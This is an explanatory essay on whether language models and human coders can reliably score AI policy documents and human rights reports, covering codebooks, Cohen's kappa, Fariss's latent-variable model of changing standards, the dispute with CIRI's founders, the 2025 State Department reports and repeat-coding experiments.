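# Can Language Models Reliably Code Policy Documents for Human Rights Commitments?

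## What it means to score a policy text for human rights commitments

Companies and governments publish principles, strategies and codes of conduct for artificial intelligence (AI), and many of these documents mention human rights. Researchers, campaign groups and international bodies score the documents by turning a published human rights standard into a list of questions, answering the questions for each text and adding up the answers. Until recently people did all of this reading, but some projects now give part of it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether the resulting scores should be trusted depends partly on the models and partly on older questions about what such scores measure.

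### Coding and codebooks

Social scientists call this work coding. A coder assigns categories or scores to a text by following the written rules in a codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes a codebook as a document that defines concepts precisely and explains how to annotate texts, and uses the word "protest" to show why one is needed. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them. A coder who relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" will produce data that suit neither project.

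The term "commitment" causes the same trouble, and at least one codebook addresses it directly. *Core UNGP Indicators* (2024), named for the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, is a set of rules for scoring a company's public documents. It comes from the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their social and environmental record. The rules consist of indicators, each a question that the coder answers for each document or, here, for each company.

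Indicator A08 covers remedy, which means putting right a harm. It has four elements:

- a public statement committing the company to remedy harms that it has caused or contributed to
- an expectation that its business partners commit to the right to remedy
- a public commitment to co-operate with courts and other complaint bodies
- a public commitment to work with partners on remedying harms directly linked to its operations, products or services

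Each indicator carries one point and the elements share it equally, so a company with two of the four statements scores 0.5.

The Alliance requires an explicit promise for all its policy indicators and gives sample wordings. Coders normally accept "commits to respect", "adheres to", "upholds" and "endorses the principles enshrined in". They reject "strives to ensure", "informed by", "consistent with" and "recognises the principles of". The distinction between endorsing principles and recognising them is small, and another organisation could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, but a written rule leaves two coders less to disagree about. Indicators can also have more than two possible answers. One of the Alliance's older metrics on the data site WikiRate, which covers what a company expects of its suppliers and other partners on core labour principles, has five.

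Here is an invented passage from the AI policy of an imaginary company:

> We support the aims of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. We will assess the privacy risks of our AI systems where appropriate. We want everyone to benefit from what we build.

Neither of the Alliance's lists contains "support the aims of", so how a coder should score the passage depends on how much inference the codebook allows.

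The coder also needs to know the unit of coding, which is the amount of text that gets one code. It may be a sentence, a passage or a whole document. The passage above yields three codes if the unit is the sentence and one if it is the document. Units vary widely in real projects. In the data that Halterman and Keith assembled, the median item from party election manifestos is 16 words long and the median news report on a protest is 437. Small units make it easy to see which words led to a code, but they can separate a promise from a condition two paragraphs later, and they can't show that something is missing. The invented passage contains nothing on remedy, but a coder can't tell that from any single sentence. The coder has to read the whole document, and even that isn't enough if the company publishes its complaints procedure on another page of its website.

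### How a language model does the coding

An LLM annotator is a large language model that receives a text and a codebook and returns the codes. Underneath, the model does one thing repeatedly: it estimates which token, meaning a word or piece of a word, comes next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain this as an enlarged form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes or a no. The model condenses the input into a long list of numbers, h. It holds a learned list of weights, w, for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts the match between the two into probabilities:

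P(next token is i) = exp(w_i · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

If the input ends with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no", the most likely continuation is one of those words, and the researcher uses that word as the code. Fang and colleagues warn that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label.

The researcher writes a prompt in two parts. The first gives standing instructions for the task and the codebook, and the second gives the document to be coded. Halterman and Keith describe each category with a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what belongs and what does not, and examples of both. Their category "riot", from a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, includes a note that a clash between students and police belongs under "violent political demonstration". Their prompt ended with an instruction to return only the label, but one small model, Mistral-7B, added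 several sentences of explanation, so the researchers' program had to extract the label. Later projects try to prevent this. The prompt in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) forbids the model to invent codes, rename them or add commentary, and requires answers in a fixed data format.

A code is hard to check without evidence, so a careful project asks for both. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes a procedure, built for interviews, that requires a justification for every code and links each code to its source segment. For policy documents, the natural equivalent is a supporting quotation. Given the first element of A08, the model returns either "yes" with a sentence copied from the policy or "no" with an empty field. A program can then catch invented quotations by checking that the sentence occurs in the document, but a reader must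 judge whether a genuine quotation supports the code.

A codebook's content matters as much for a model as for a person, and the text of a law is a poor substitute for a coding rule. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) includes a short codebook entry for court cases that assigns the label "Article03" to cases that violate Article 3, followed by the text of the ban on torture. The entry states the right but doesn't define what counts as violating it. The same paper recommends avoiding circular definitions. Pasting the Universal Declaration's article on privacy into a prompt creates a similar problem, because the article doesn't specify which words commit a company to that right.

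A model's answer also depends on its settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of the next token. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, it will answer "yes" about six times in ten at a temperature of 1, and should always answer "yes" at 0. In practice, answers can vary even at 0. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers change their commercial systems without notice, and that open models on a researcher's own machine sometimes give different outputs under identical settings. It recommends reporting the model version (one fixed release of a model), the configuration and the date. Researchers who score policy texts for human rights commitments should also report the prompt and the codebook.

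### The frameworks

The rights framework is the published standard that coders use to score a text. Frameworks differ in whom they address and whether they are binding, and both differences affect what a commitment can mean.

The oldest human rights standard in common use is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. It is addressed mainly to states and is not binding in the way a treaty is, although many lawyers hold that parts of it have become binding custom. Two 1966 treaties, known as the International Covenants, turned most of its contents into law for the states that ratify them. One covers civil and political rights, and the other covers economic, social and cultural rights. The three texts together make up the International Bill of Human Rights.

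Companies enter the picture with the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Principles apply to all states and all businesses of any size, and they create no new obligations in international law. States already have duties under the treaties. Businesses have what the Principles call a responsibility to respect human rights, separate from legal liability. Principle 15 divides it into three parts, and most company scorecards follow the division:

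- **A policy commitment.** This is a public statement with approval from the most senior level of the business. It draws on relevant expertise, tells staff and partners what the company expects of them, and carries through into operating procedures.
- **Due diligence.** The company assesses its actual and potential effects on people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them.
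- **Remedy.** The company has processes for putting right the harms that it causes or contributes to.

A coder who has only the policy can verify some requirements but not others. Publication is easy to confirm, but the text may not mention board approval.

The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a standard specific to AI, the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, in November 2021. It addresses governments, offers ethical guidance to everyone else who builds or uses AI, and recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis".

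The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, chose a treaty instead. Its Framework Convention on AI requires each party to adopt measures on risk assessment and on remedies for violations. Each party must apply the convention to what public authorities do with AI and to what private actors do with it on their behalf. It must also address the risks from other private actors, but it may choose how and announces its choice in a declaration. Among the signatories, Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to these actors, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. The treaty does not cover national defence.

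The Council of Europe (2026) calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. On that record, the convention does not yet bind anyone, so a coder who marks it "binding" would correctly identify the type of document but misstate its current legal force.

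This makes citations harder to score. A company cannot ratify a covenant, so citing one means something different in a corporate policy than in a government strategy. A company can, however, commit to respecting the rights in the International Bill, which Principle 12 of the Guiding Principles includes in the minimum list of rights that businesses should respect. A state that has ratified the covenants owes its citizens certain protections whether or not its AI strategy mentions them, so we can't infer anything about those duties from a low score for the strategy.

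### Words, strength and conduct

A "human rights commitment score" might measure the words of a text, such as whether it names a right or a treaty. It might measure the strength of the commitment, meaning how firmly the author has bound itself, to what, and with which exceptions. Or it might claim to measure conduct. In the invented passage, a keyword search will find the mention of the Universal Declaration. Scoring strength requires judging whether "support the aims of" binds the company to anything. Nothing in the passage shows the company's conduct, such as whether it has ever assessed a privacy risk.

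Strength is the hardest of these to write rules for. A list of weak phrases such as "where appropriate" is not enough, because how much that phrase weakens a commitment depends on who decides what is appropriate and whether anyone can challenge the decision. The phrase also appears in treaties, where it leaves discretion just as it does in a policy. Article 16 of the Council of Europe's convention, for example, requires states to provide for the testing of AI systems "where appropriate".

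Assessing a company's conduct requires evidence beyond its policy text. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024), the full version of the method behind the core indicators, gives policy commitments 5% of the total score, company practices such as wages and child labour controls 20%, and responses to serious allegations another 20%. *Documenting Business Respect for Human Rights* (2020), which applied the core indicators to Danish companies, cautions that it measures the companies' documentation, "not their actual behaviour".

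The Alliance reports a close correlation between companies' scores on the core indicators and on the full method, which might suggest that the core indicators can stand in for the full method. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the full method includes the core indicators. The correlation alone can't show whether the rest reflects a real link between paperwork and practice or large companies that disclose a lot about everything.

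The Guiding Principles can also be used to score an AI system directly. This is easy to confuse with scoring its maker's policy, but a company with an excellent policy could still make a system that scores badly. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, used the principles to judge how five language models write political news, with a false claim about Haitian immigrants from the 2024 US presidential debate as the test case. They looked at how severe a harm would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it was and whether it could be repaired.

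### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent coding of the same text gives the same result, and validity is how far a score measures what it is said to measure. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, stress that a perfectly stable measure can still be biased. For example, an annotator that treats every mention of the Universal Declaration as a commitment will return the same codes each time, but it will consistently miscode texts that mention the Declaration without committing to anything.

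The simplest measure of reliability is the share of texts on which two coders agree. For rare features it misleads badly. Suppose two coders each go through 100 AI policies looking for a commitment to remedy:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **Coder A: no** | 5 | 86 | 91 |
| **Total** | 9 | 91 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 86 = 90 policies, or 90%. But most policies contain no such commitment, and two people who mostly answer "no" will agree often even if they never open the documents. Each coder says "yes" to 9% of the policies. If they scattered those answers at random, both would say "yes" 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8% of the time and both would say "no" 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of the time. Chance alone therefore produces 83.6% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the coders actually fill:

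kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.39 is poor. It is low because the coders agreed on only 4 of the 14 policies where at least one of them found a remedy commitment, as the table shows. A program that answered "no" to every policy would agree with either coder 91% of the time, which is more than the coders agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

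Kappa depends on how common the feature is. If the coders had agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes and split on the other ten as before, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. This sensitivity seems useful for remedy commitments, since the purpose of the coding is to find the few policies that contain one, though some statisticians regard it as a defect. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction for chance to any number of coders, to data with some codes missing, and to ordered scales such as 0, 1 and 2, where it can treat a one-step disagreement as less serious than a two-step one.

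Validity has no such formula. Researchers usually check it by having trained people code a random sample of the documents and comparing the model's codes with theirs. Fang and colleagues advise keeping this sample out of the prompt and any training, and deciding beforehand what level of agreement is good enough for the purpose. They add that where human coders agree only moderately, researchers shouldn't expect a model to match them almost perfectly.

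The labels in the sample can also be wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that the same coder would probably label some texts differently a year later, and they cite an audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets in which, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Comparing the model's labels with the coders' also can't expose errors in the codebook. If the codebook wrongly counts a mention of the Universal Declaration as a commitment, the trained coders and the model will both count it, and kappa will be high.

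## Statistical models of human rights scores and the dispute over changing standards

Political scientists were scoring human rights documents decades before language models could help, and they still disagree about whether a score from 1985 can be compared with one from 2010. Most of these documents are annual reports on how governments behave rather than on what they promise, but the coding is much the same.

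### Two scales from the same reports

Most of this research concerns physical integrity rights, meaning protection from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state. It relies mainly on two data sets, both of which draw on the US State Department's annual *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* and Amnesty International's annual report.

The Political Terror Scale grades each country from 1 to 5 each year, with 5 the worst. The *Political Terror Scale* page from QoG, a data institute at the University of Gothenburg, lists the definitions. At level 1, the rule of law is secure, nobody goes to prison for their views and torture is rare or exceptional. At level 3, political imprisonment is extensive and political murder may be common. At level 5, terror reaches the whole population. Coders grade each organisation's reports separately, so a country can get a 2 based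 on the State Department's reports and a 3 based on Amnesty's. They now grade Human Rights Watch's reports too. They count only abuses by state actors, according to the Political Terror Scale's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines*.

The Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) data score the four rights separately. A country gets 2 for a right if there were no violations, 1 if there were fewer than 50 and 0 if there were 50 or more, and the four scores add up to an index from 0 to 8. The reports seldom contain counts, however. Clark and Sikkink (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, explain that coders usually go by the language, so wording that suggests a pattern of abuse rather than isolated incidents often earns a 0. CIRI combines the two organisations' reports into one score, but published descriptions disagree about which report prevails when they conflict. Clark and Sikkink describe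 the State Department's as the primary source, while Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, says Amnesty's takes precedence.

Producing a human rights score takes two stages. Monitors first learn about some of what a government did and report it, and researchers then code the report as a number. Errors can enter at either stage, and careful coding can't recover what a report left out. Fariss considers the coding reliable, in the sense that the scales consistently represent the content of the reports. Problems arise when researchers treat a measure of reported abuse as a measure of actual abuse.

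### Why the scores stayed flat

Average scores on both scales barely moved between the late 1970s and 2010. Over the same period, democracy spread, human rights treaties gained members and monitoring improved. Some studies found that countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture had worse records than countries that had not. These changes may have done nothing to improve human rights, or there may have been an improvement that the scores did not capture.

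Clark and Sikkink favour the second explanation and call the problem the "human rights information paradox". In 1975 there were very few reliable sources on abuses anywhere. As organisations multiplied and reported on more kinds of violation, a country could appear to be getting worse simply because outsiders knew more about it. Their 2010 draft looks for signs of this in Latin America:

- Scores on both scales correlated to some degree with the length of the report, even after the analysis allowed for the underlying level of abuse.
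- In Brazil, coders scored later periods of widespread police abuse about as severely as the earlier period of large-scale disappearances and deaths.
- Truth commissions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Guatemala and Peru later compiled yearly figures for deaths and disappearances. Set against those figures, the scores were "sticky": they tended to stay at the worst levels in severe cases, so improvements were harder to detect than deterioration.

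The truth commission comparison is the most informative of these because it uses a source outside the annual reports. It covers only five countries, though, and Clark and Sikkink call the overall effects mild to moderate. In their later published article, Clark and Sikkink (2013) also find information effects in both the reports and the coded data.

Fariss calls this the changing standard of accountability and gives three causes. Monitors look harder for abuse, look in more places, and classify more acts as abuse. Amnesty, for example, began by campaigning for political prisoners and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had been carrying them out since the 1960s. Courts have also become stricter. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously classified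 as inhuman and degrading treatment.

The State Department's reports on Guatemala, which Fariss uses as an example, show why the scores are hard to interpret:

| | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words on torture** | 329 | 562 | 3,669 |
| **Words in whole report** | 3,930 | 5,768 | 32,064 |
| **CIRI torture score** | 0 (frequent) | 1 (some) | 0 (frequent) |

The 2001 score is the same as the 1981 score, but it is based on a torture section 11 times as long. The scores alone can't show whether torture had returned to its 1981 level or whether there was less torture but the department knew much more about it.

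According to *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs*, David Richards, one of CIRI's founders, found the global scales stable, with few exceptions, and argued that specific words such as "widespread", "systematic" and "extensive" determine the score, however long the report is. Clark and Sikkink (2016) addressed his points on word counts, the Latin American cases and the global averages in *Response to David L. Richards*. Richards's point about key words describes the coding rules well, but it doesn't rule out a change in reporting, since a monitor with more sources may be more willing to write "widespread" about the same conduct.

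### Fariss's model

Fariss tries to separate the two explanations with a latent variable model, which uses several imperfect indicators to estimate a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Examiners use the same family of models to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the quantity is θ_it, the respect for physical integrity rights that country *i* shows in year *t*, with higher values meaning more respect.

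The model has 13 indicators. Eight are report-based: the four CIRI scores, the Political Terror Scale's Amnesty and State Department grades, and two other torture scales. The other five are event-based. Each is a yes-or-no record, drawn from news and historical sources, of whether a particular kind of extreme event happened, such as genocide or political executions.

For report-based indicator *j*, the probability that a country gets score *k* is

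P(y_itj = k) = F(α_tjk − θ_it β_j) − F(α_tj,k−1 − θ_it β_j)

F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weight β_j measures how strongly the indicator responds to the hidden level. The α terms are cut-points, the thresholds between adjacent scores. The CIRI torture scale has two, one between 0 and 1 and another between 1 and 2. Fariss's innovation is the subscript *t* on the cut-points, which allows the thresholds to differ from year to year. For the event-based indicators he drops this subscript, so their thresholds stay fixed.

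Moving thresholds can hide improvement. For a hypothetical country with θ = 0, β = 1, and CIRI torture cut-points at −1 and 1, the chance of scoring 0, for frequent torture, is F(−1), or about 27%. If monitors become stricter and both cut-points rise by 1, that chance rises to F(0), or 50%, even though the country has not changed. To get back to 27%, it would have to raise its hidden level of respect to 1. Its expected score would then be the same as before, and the average score of many such countries would stay flat.

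The model's starting assumptions centre each country's level on its level the year before, and each cut-point on its own previous value, so both can drift. Fariss estimates all the parameters together for 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010, then compares the result with a version in which all the cut-points are constant.

With moving cut-points, average respect for human rights falls until the late 1970s and then rises. The cut-points became stricter over time for six of the eight report-based indicators. The exceptions were CIRI's score for political imprisonment and a torture scale that covers only 1995 to 2005. Fariss finds the first exception reassuring because he would expect the least change in political imprisonment, which Amnesty originally set out to document. The moving version had a deviance information criterion of 53,706, compared with 55,027 for the constant version. This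 criterion measures fit and penalises complexity. Lower values are better, and a difference of 10 counts as substantial.

The correction also changes the association between ratifying the Convention Against Torture and respect for human rights, from negative under a constant standard to positive under a changing one. The two estimates clearly differ (p < 0.004), but the evidence for the positive association alone is weak (p < 0.098), and Fariss warns that neither regression can establish causation. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) extends the analysis to other human rights treaties and again finds that ratification is associated with more respect.

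### Where the trend comes from

This result depends on the event-based data more than it may appear to. If the hidden level of every country rises by 1 in a given year, and each report-based cut-point in that year rises by β_j, then every α − θβ in the formula stays the same, and so does the predicted probability of every report-based score. Apart from the starting assumptions, only the indicators with fixed thresholds can distinguish a world where every country improved and monitors grew stricter from a world where neither happened. Those indicators record mass killing and other extreme repression.

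Fariss defends this choice on two grounds. Compilers of event data revise old entries when historians or truth commissions find new evidence, whereas nobody rewrites the 1981 State Department report. Extreme events are also easier to identify than torture. If the standard for reports had stayed constant, he argues, the people recording mass killings would have had to define them more and more loosely, which seems unlikely.

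David Cingranelli, CIRI's other founder, and Mikhail Filippov reject the model. They first objected to its specification and to how it extrapolated from the data in the *British Journal of Political Science*. Fariss replied in 2018 with *Are Things Really Getting Better?*, on how to validate such models. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) then replaced every indicator of lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and estimated the model again. The improving trend was identical. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar effect on the hidden level, the improvement disappeared.

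In their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov generated the random numbers in several ways, including reshuffling each country's real scores, and got similar trends each time. Records of mass killing became rarer over the period, and five mass-killing indicators alone produced country trends much like Fariss's. They projected the scores to 2050 by repeating one decade's mass killings and using random values for everything else. Repeating 2001–2010 or 1991–2000 produced steady improvement, but repeating 1981–1990 produced none. They also consider some of the country results implausible, including how the trend for the United States compares with those for Afghanistan and for Mongolia when it was a Soviet satellite.

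The random-number test is less damaging than it sounds. If the average trend has to come from the fixed indicators, randomizing the others should leave it roughly unchanged. But the test does show that the apparent improvement on torture is inferred from data about mass killing.

That inference depends on Fariss's explicit assumption that all 13 indicators reflect a single underlying level of repression. If governments stopped committing massacres but kept torturing at the same rate, event data would improve while report-based scores stayed flat. The model would account for this difference by moving the cut-points, and it would fit better than a model with constant cut-points. The better fit is therefore evidence that the two kinds of indicator diverged, but the cause could be stricter monitors or different trends in different kinds of abuse.

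The event data also have a gap, since three of the five series end by 1988 and one starts in 1989. Only the record of genocide and politicide (the destruction of a political group) covers both 1985 and 1995, so the comparison across the end of the Cold War depends heavily on that series.

In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) replied that the standard changed in how monitors produce documents, and that his critics had wrongly looked for the change in how academics code them. He added simulations and models with a different treatment of time, which again showed improvement. The distinction between reporting and coding is correct and important, because CIRI's stable coding rules don't prove that the standard behind the reports is stable. But the distinction doesn't by itself show that torture declined along with mass killing.

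The critics' flat trend has the opposite weakness. If report-based scores help set the trend, they must mean the same thing in 1985 and 2005, and the Guatemalan reports give some reason to doubt that they do. Settling the dispute would require a long record of torture from a source other than monitors' annual reports, which neither side has. The case for some change in the standard seems strong, but the size of the improvement in rights other than freedom from mass killing is much less certain.

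### Fixed rules or updated rules

Data projects also have to decide whether to change their own codebooks. The Political Terror Scale has kept the same definitions for its five levels throughout its series, which goes back to 1976, but it has added Human Rights Watch's reports as a source and split territories such as Israel and Palestine into separate units.

CIRI's successor, CIRIGHTS, took the other course. *CIRIGHTS* (Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli, 2024) describes a project that covers about 195 countries and scores 25 rights for each year since 1981, mostly on the same scale of 0 to 2. At least two people score each right independently, and a lead researcher settles any disagreement they can't resolve. The team revises its guidelines as international law and the topics in the reports change. For example, the new rules on free speech cover blocked access to social media, which the old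 CIRI rules did not. The team also looks for suspicious patterns in old scores and corrects them, so some CIRIGHTS scores differ from the CIRI scores for the same country and year.

Both policies can distort comparisons over time. Under fixed rules, a government that stops closing newspapers and starts blocking websites may appear to have become freer. Under updated rules, the coder catches the new tactic, but a lower score may partly reflect a longer list of things to look for. Mark and colleagues accept that the standard changes and regard this as partly a matter of theory, since societies recognise new rights as new harms appear. They also argue that leaders have learned to violate rights in ways that are harder to detect, which would push the scores in the opposite direction from Fariss's effect. They cite a comparison of human and machine scoring that traced the bias to changes in the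 reports rather than in the coders.

The scales also differ in whether they apply the same standard to every country. Mark and colleagues report that the Political Terror Scale takes population into account, so China isn't judged by the same standard as Trinidad and Tobago. CIRIGHTS applies one standard to all countries and leaves any weighting to the researchers who use the data.

### The State Department's 2025 reports

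The standard discussed so far changed gradually and, on Fariss's account, became stricter. In the State Department's reports for 2024, released in August 2025, it changed suddenly and mostly became less strict.

Congress has required these reports since the 1970s. An appendix that ABC News (2025) quotes describes the new ones as "streamlined" and explains that the department kept statistical data to a minimum because such data are generally available online. A spokesperson told Axios (*State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports*, 2025) that the changes removed redundancy and made the reports more readable. Amnesty's US branch told Axios that the documentation was very selective. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) reports that the department's reorganisation closed most of the offices in its human rights bureau, including most of those whose staff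 followed particular countries.

According to Freedom House, which publishes its own ratings of political freedom, the State Department's new human rights reports dropped their sections on peaceful assembly, election abuses, corruption, prison conditions and fair trial. Zhu and Van Schaack, in *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting*, compared the new reports with earlier ones and found that terms such as "systematic" and "widespread" appeared roughly 70–80% less often. Richards holds that these words lower a score.

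Van Schaack was an ambassador in the Biden administration, and the article is openly hostile to the changes, but readers can easily check many of its findings against the reports. The Israel report went from 103 pages to nine. The El Salvador report was 75% shorter and found "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses", although the previous year's had documented torture and deaths in custody. Zhu and Van Schaack also describe a November 2025 order that tells staff to count new things as violations, including diversity programmes and hate speech laws. So the standard is becoming looser on some subjects and stricter on others.

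They used ChatGPT for the comparison. Several times it produced made-up quotations from the reports, which they caught by checking the originals.

A series that depends on these reports now has a break in it. Under the CIRI rules, a coder who reads that there were no credible reports of abuse has little choice but to give a good score. For fair trial or freedom of assembly, the text may contain nothing to score. The Political Terror Scale team graded the new reports as usual and published the results by source. On the State Department's reports, 65 of 198 countries and territories (32.8%) got the best grade, against 32 of 153 (20.9%) on Amnesty's. That gap alone proves little, because the State Department covers more places, and many of the extra ones may be small and peaceful. A fair test would compare the same countries on both sources before and after the change. The separate grades make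 that possible, and they also let researchers exclude the State Department's reports. Researchers can't do that with CIRIGHTS for any right it scores from those reports alone.

Fariss's correction would help only in part. His cut-points can move in either direction, so in principle they could account for a general softening of standards. But they vary by year and not by country, so the model assumes that monitors apply the same standard to every country in a given year. If the department was gentler with the administration's allies than with its adversaries, as Zhu and Van Schaack conclude, the model would show the allies as having improved.

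### When the text is the commitment

Scoring an AI policy for human rights commitments avoids much of this. The commitments are the words that a company or government published, so no monitor such as Amnesty has to discover and report them, and the score doesn't depend on how hard a monitor looked. Someone still has to decide which documents to collect, though, and a company can rewrite a web page without announcing it.

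Coders must still choose which year's standard to apply. A codebook based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention would give a low score to AI principles that a company published in 2018, because they would omit things called for by standards that did not yet exist. That score would be reasonable for measuring what the company promises by today's standards, but unfair for judging whether it kept up with its time.

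The worst option is to score each document once, in its own year, with whatever codebook is current. If companies promise more every year while the codebook also demands more, the average score can stay flat for the same reason that Fariss gives for the older scales. Updating the codebook is fine as long as the project also rescores the old documents. Rescoring is expensive with human coders and much cheaper with a language model, so a project could score its whole archive under both the old and the new rules and publish both series. Fariss wrote in 2014 that the comparability of documents over time matters whether experts or automated methods do the coding.

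Commitments have no equivalent of his event data to serve as a fixed reference, so it is hard to tell a change in the documents from a change in the scoring. The nearest substitute is probably a set of old policies that the project rescores whenever it changes the codebook or the model version. Since those texts stay the same, any shift in their scores beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the codebook or the model.

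## Repeat-coding experiments with human coders and language models

The most direct way to check whether a scoring standard has changed is to code the same document twice and compare the scores. Because the text is the same, any difference must come from the coder, the rules or chance. One team has done this with the people who score human rights reports, and several others have done it with language models.

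### Classifiers that learned from old reports

Two studies first looked for a changing standard with text classifiers, programs that learn from human-scored documents which words go with which scores and then predict the scores of new documents. Once trained, a classifier always gives the same text the same score, like a coder whose standard stopped changing in the last year of the training data.

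Greene, Park and Colaresi, in *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs*, trained classifiers on State Department reports and their Political Terror Scale grades. Each classifier learned from ten consecutive years of reports, with the earliest period starting in 1978, and then predicted the grades of reports from 2006 to 2010. A typical classifier correctly graded about 75% of the other reports from its own decade, whichever decade that was, compared with 20% for random guessing among five grades. On the 2006–2010 reports, classifiers trained on older reports were less accurate. So the early reports were no harder to grade, but the relationship between the reports' wording and their grades had changed over time.

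Some of the change is in which words predict the worst grades. Words such as "displaced", "food", "mines" and "raped" became more useful predictors. "Regularly" and "routinely", which the scale's codebook treats as signs of severity, kept the same modest importance throughout, as Richards would expect, but "widespread" and "numerous" did not. The classifiers' mistakes are harder to explain if the standard simply became stricter. Old classifiers should then predict milder grades than recent coders gave, but they did not err consistently in either direction, and several predicted harsher grades.

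In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, Arnon, Haschke and Park repeated the test with 29 classifiers, some of them neural networks. The earlier study had used whole State Department reports, so they used only the section of each report that the Political Terror Scale's coders use. They also ran the test on Amnesty's reports and on the CIRI scores. They trained the classifiers on windows from 1977–86 to 2002–11 and had them predict scores for 2012–16. Accuracy rose by 20% to 30% as the training window moved later, and classifiers trained on the latest window got 190 to 280 more scores right than those trained on the earliest. This time the classifiers trained on older reports tended to give more lenient scores, as Fariss's model of a changing standard predicts.

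The results for individual rights are more surprising. Accuracy rose by about 25% to 40% for torture and political imprisonment as the training data became more recent, but hardly changed for killings and disappearances. (CIRI's scores stop in 2011, so these classifiers must have used earlier test years.) Fariss had found that political imprisonment was the one CIRI score whose threshold had not become stricter. Arnon and colleagues point out that the reports gained many new subheadings on torture and detention but few on killings or disappearances, which fits their result.

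Falling accuracy alone doesn't prove a stricter standard. A classifier trained on the 1977–86 reports can't make much use of terms that monitors adopted later, so new vocabulary would reduce its accuracy even if every coder and monitor kept the same standard. The lean towards leniency is better evidence of a stricter standard, but only one of the two studies found it. Neither test can show whether the change happened when monitors wrote the reports or when academics graded them.

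### The 2016 experiment on coders

To separate these explanations, Arnon and colleagues ran an experiment inside the Political Terror Scale's annual coding. In autumn 2016, they mixed about 200 State Department reports on 2005 into the reports on 2015 that the team was about to grade, and removed dates and other obvious signs of the year from both sets. Eight coders each received 50 to 60 randomly assigned reports from each year, and no coder received the same country twice. The coders knew that they were in an experiment and that some reports might be old, but they didn't know the experiment's purpose. The team settled disagreements in its usual way.

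The researchers could then compare the new grades for 177 of the 2005 reports with the grades that the project had given them in 2006:

| Grade in 2016 compared with 2006 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Two grades milder | 2 |
| One grade milder | 36 |
| Same | 118 |
| One grade harsher | 21 |

Two thirds of the reports kept their grade. The average fell from 2.56 to 2.45, so the 2016 coders were slightly more lenient, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37; 95% confidence interval from 0.34 milder to 0.13 harsher). The researchers concluded that the coders had probably not changed, and that the shift in the classifier tests came from how monitors gather information and write.

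### Why this doesn't prove that coders never drift

The non-significant result means that the data could not rule out a shift of zero, but the confidence interval also includes a shift of 0.3, which would mean about three countries in ten moving a grade in the same direction. The team had planned the experiment around a shift of that size and had a 78% chance of detecting one. If the true shift were 0.1, the test would have only about a one in seven chance of detecting it, given a standard error of 0.12.

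The choice of test also made a small drift harder to see. The researchers compared the two averages as if they came from separate groups of reports, but both cover the same 177 reports. Most of the spread in grades exists because some countries are peaceful and others are at war, and subtracting each report's old grade from its new one removes that spread. Applied to the counts in the table, this paired calculation gives an average change of −0.11 (standard error about 0.045, p about 0.02), so the coders do seem to have drifted a little. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same eight people produced all the new grades and one lenient person would affect many reports.

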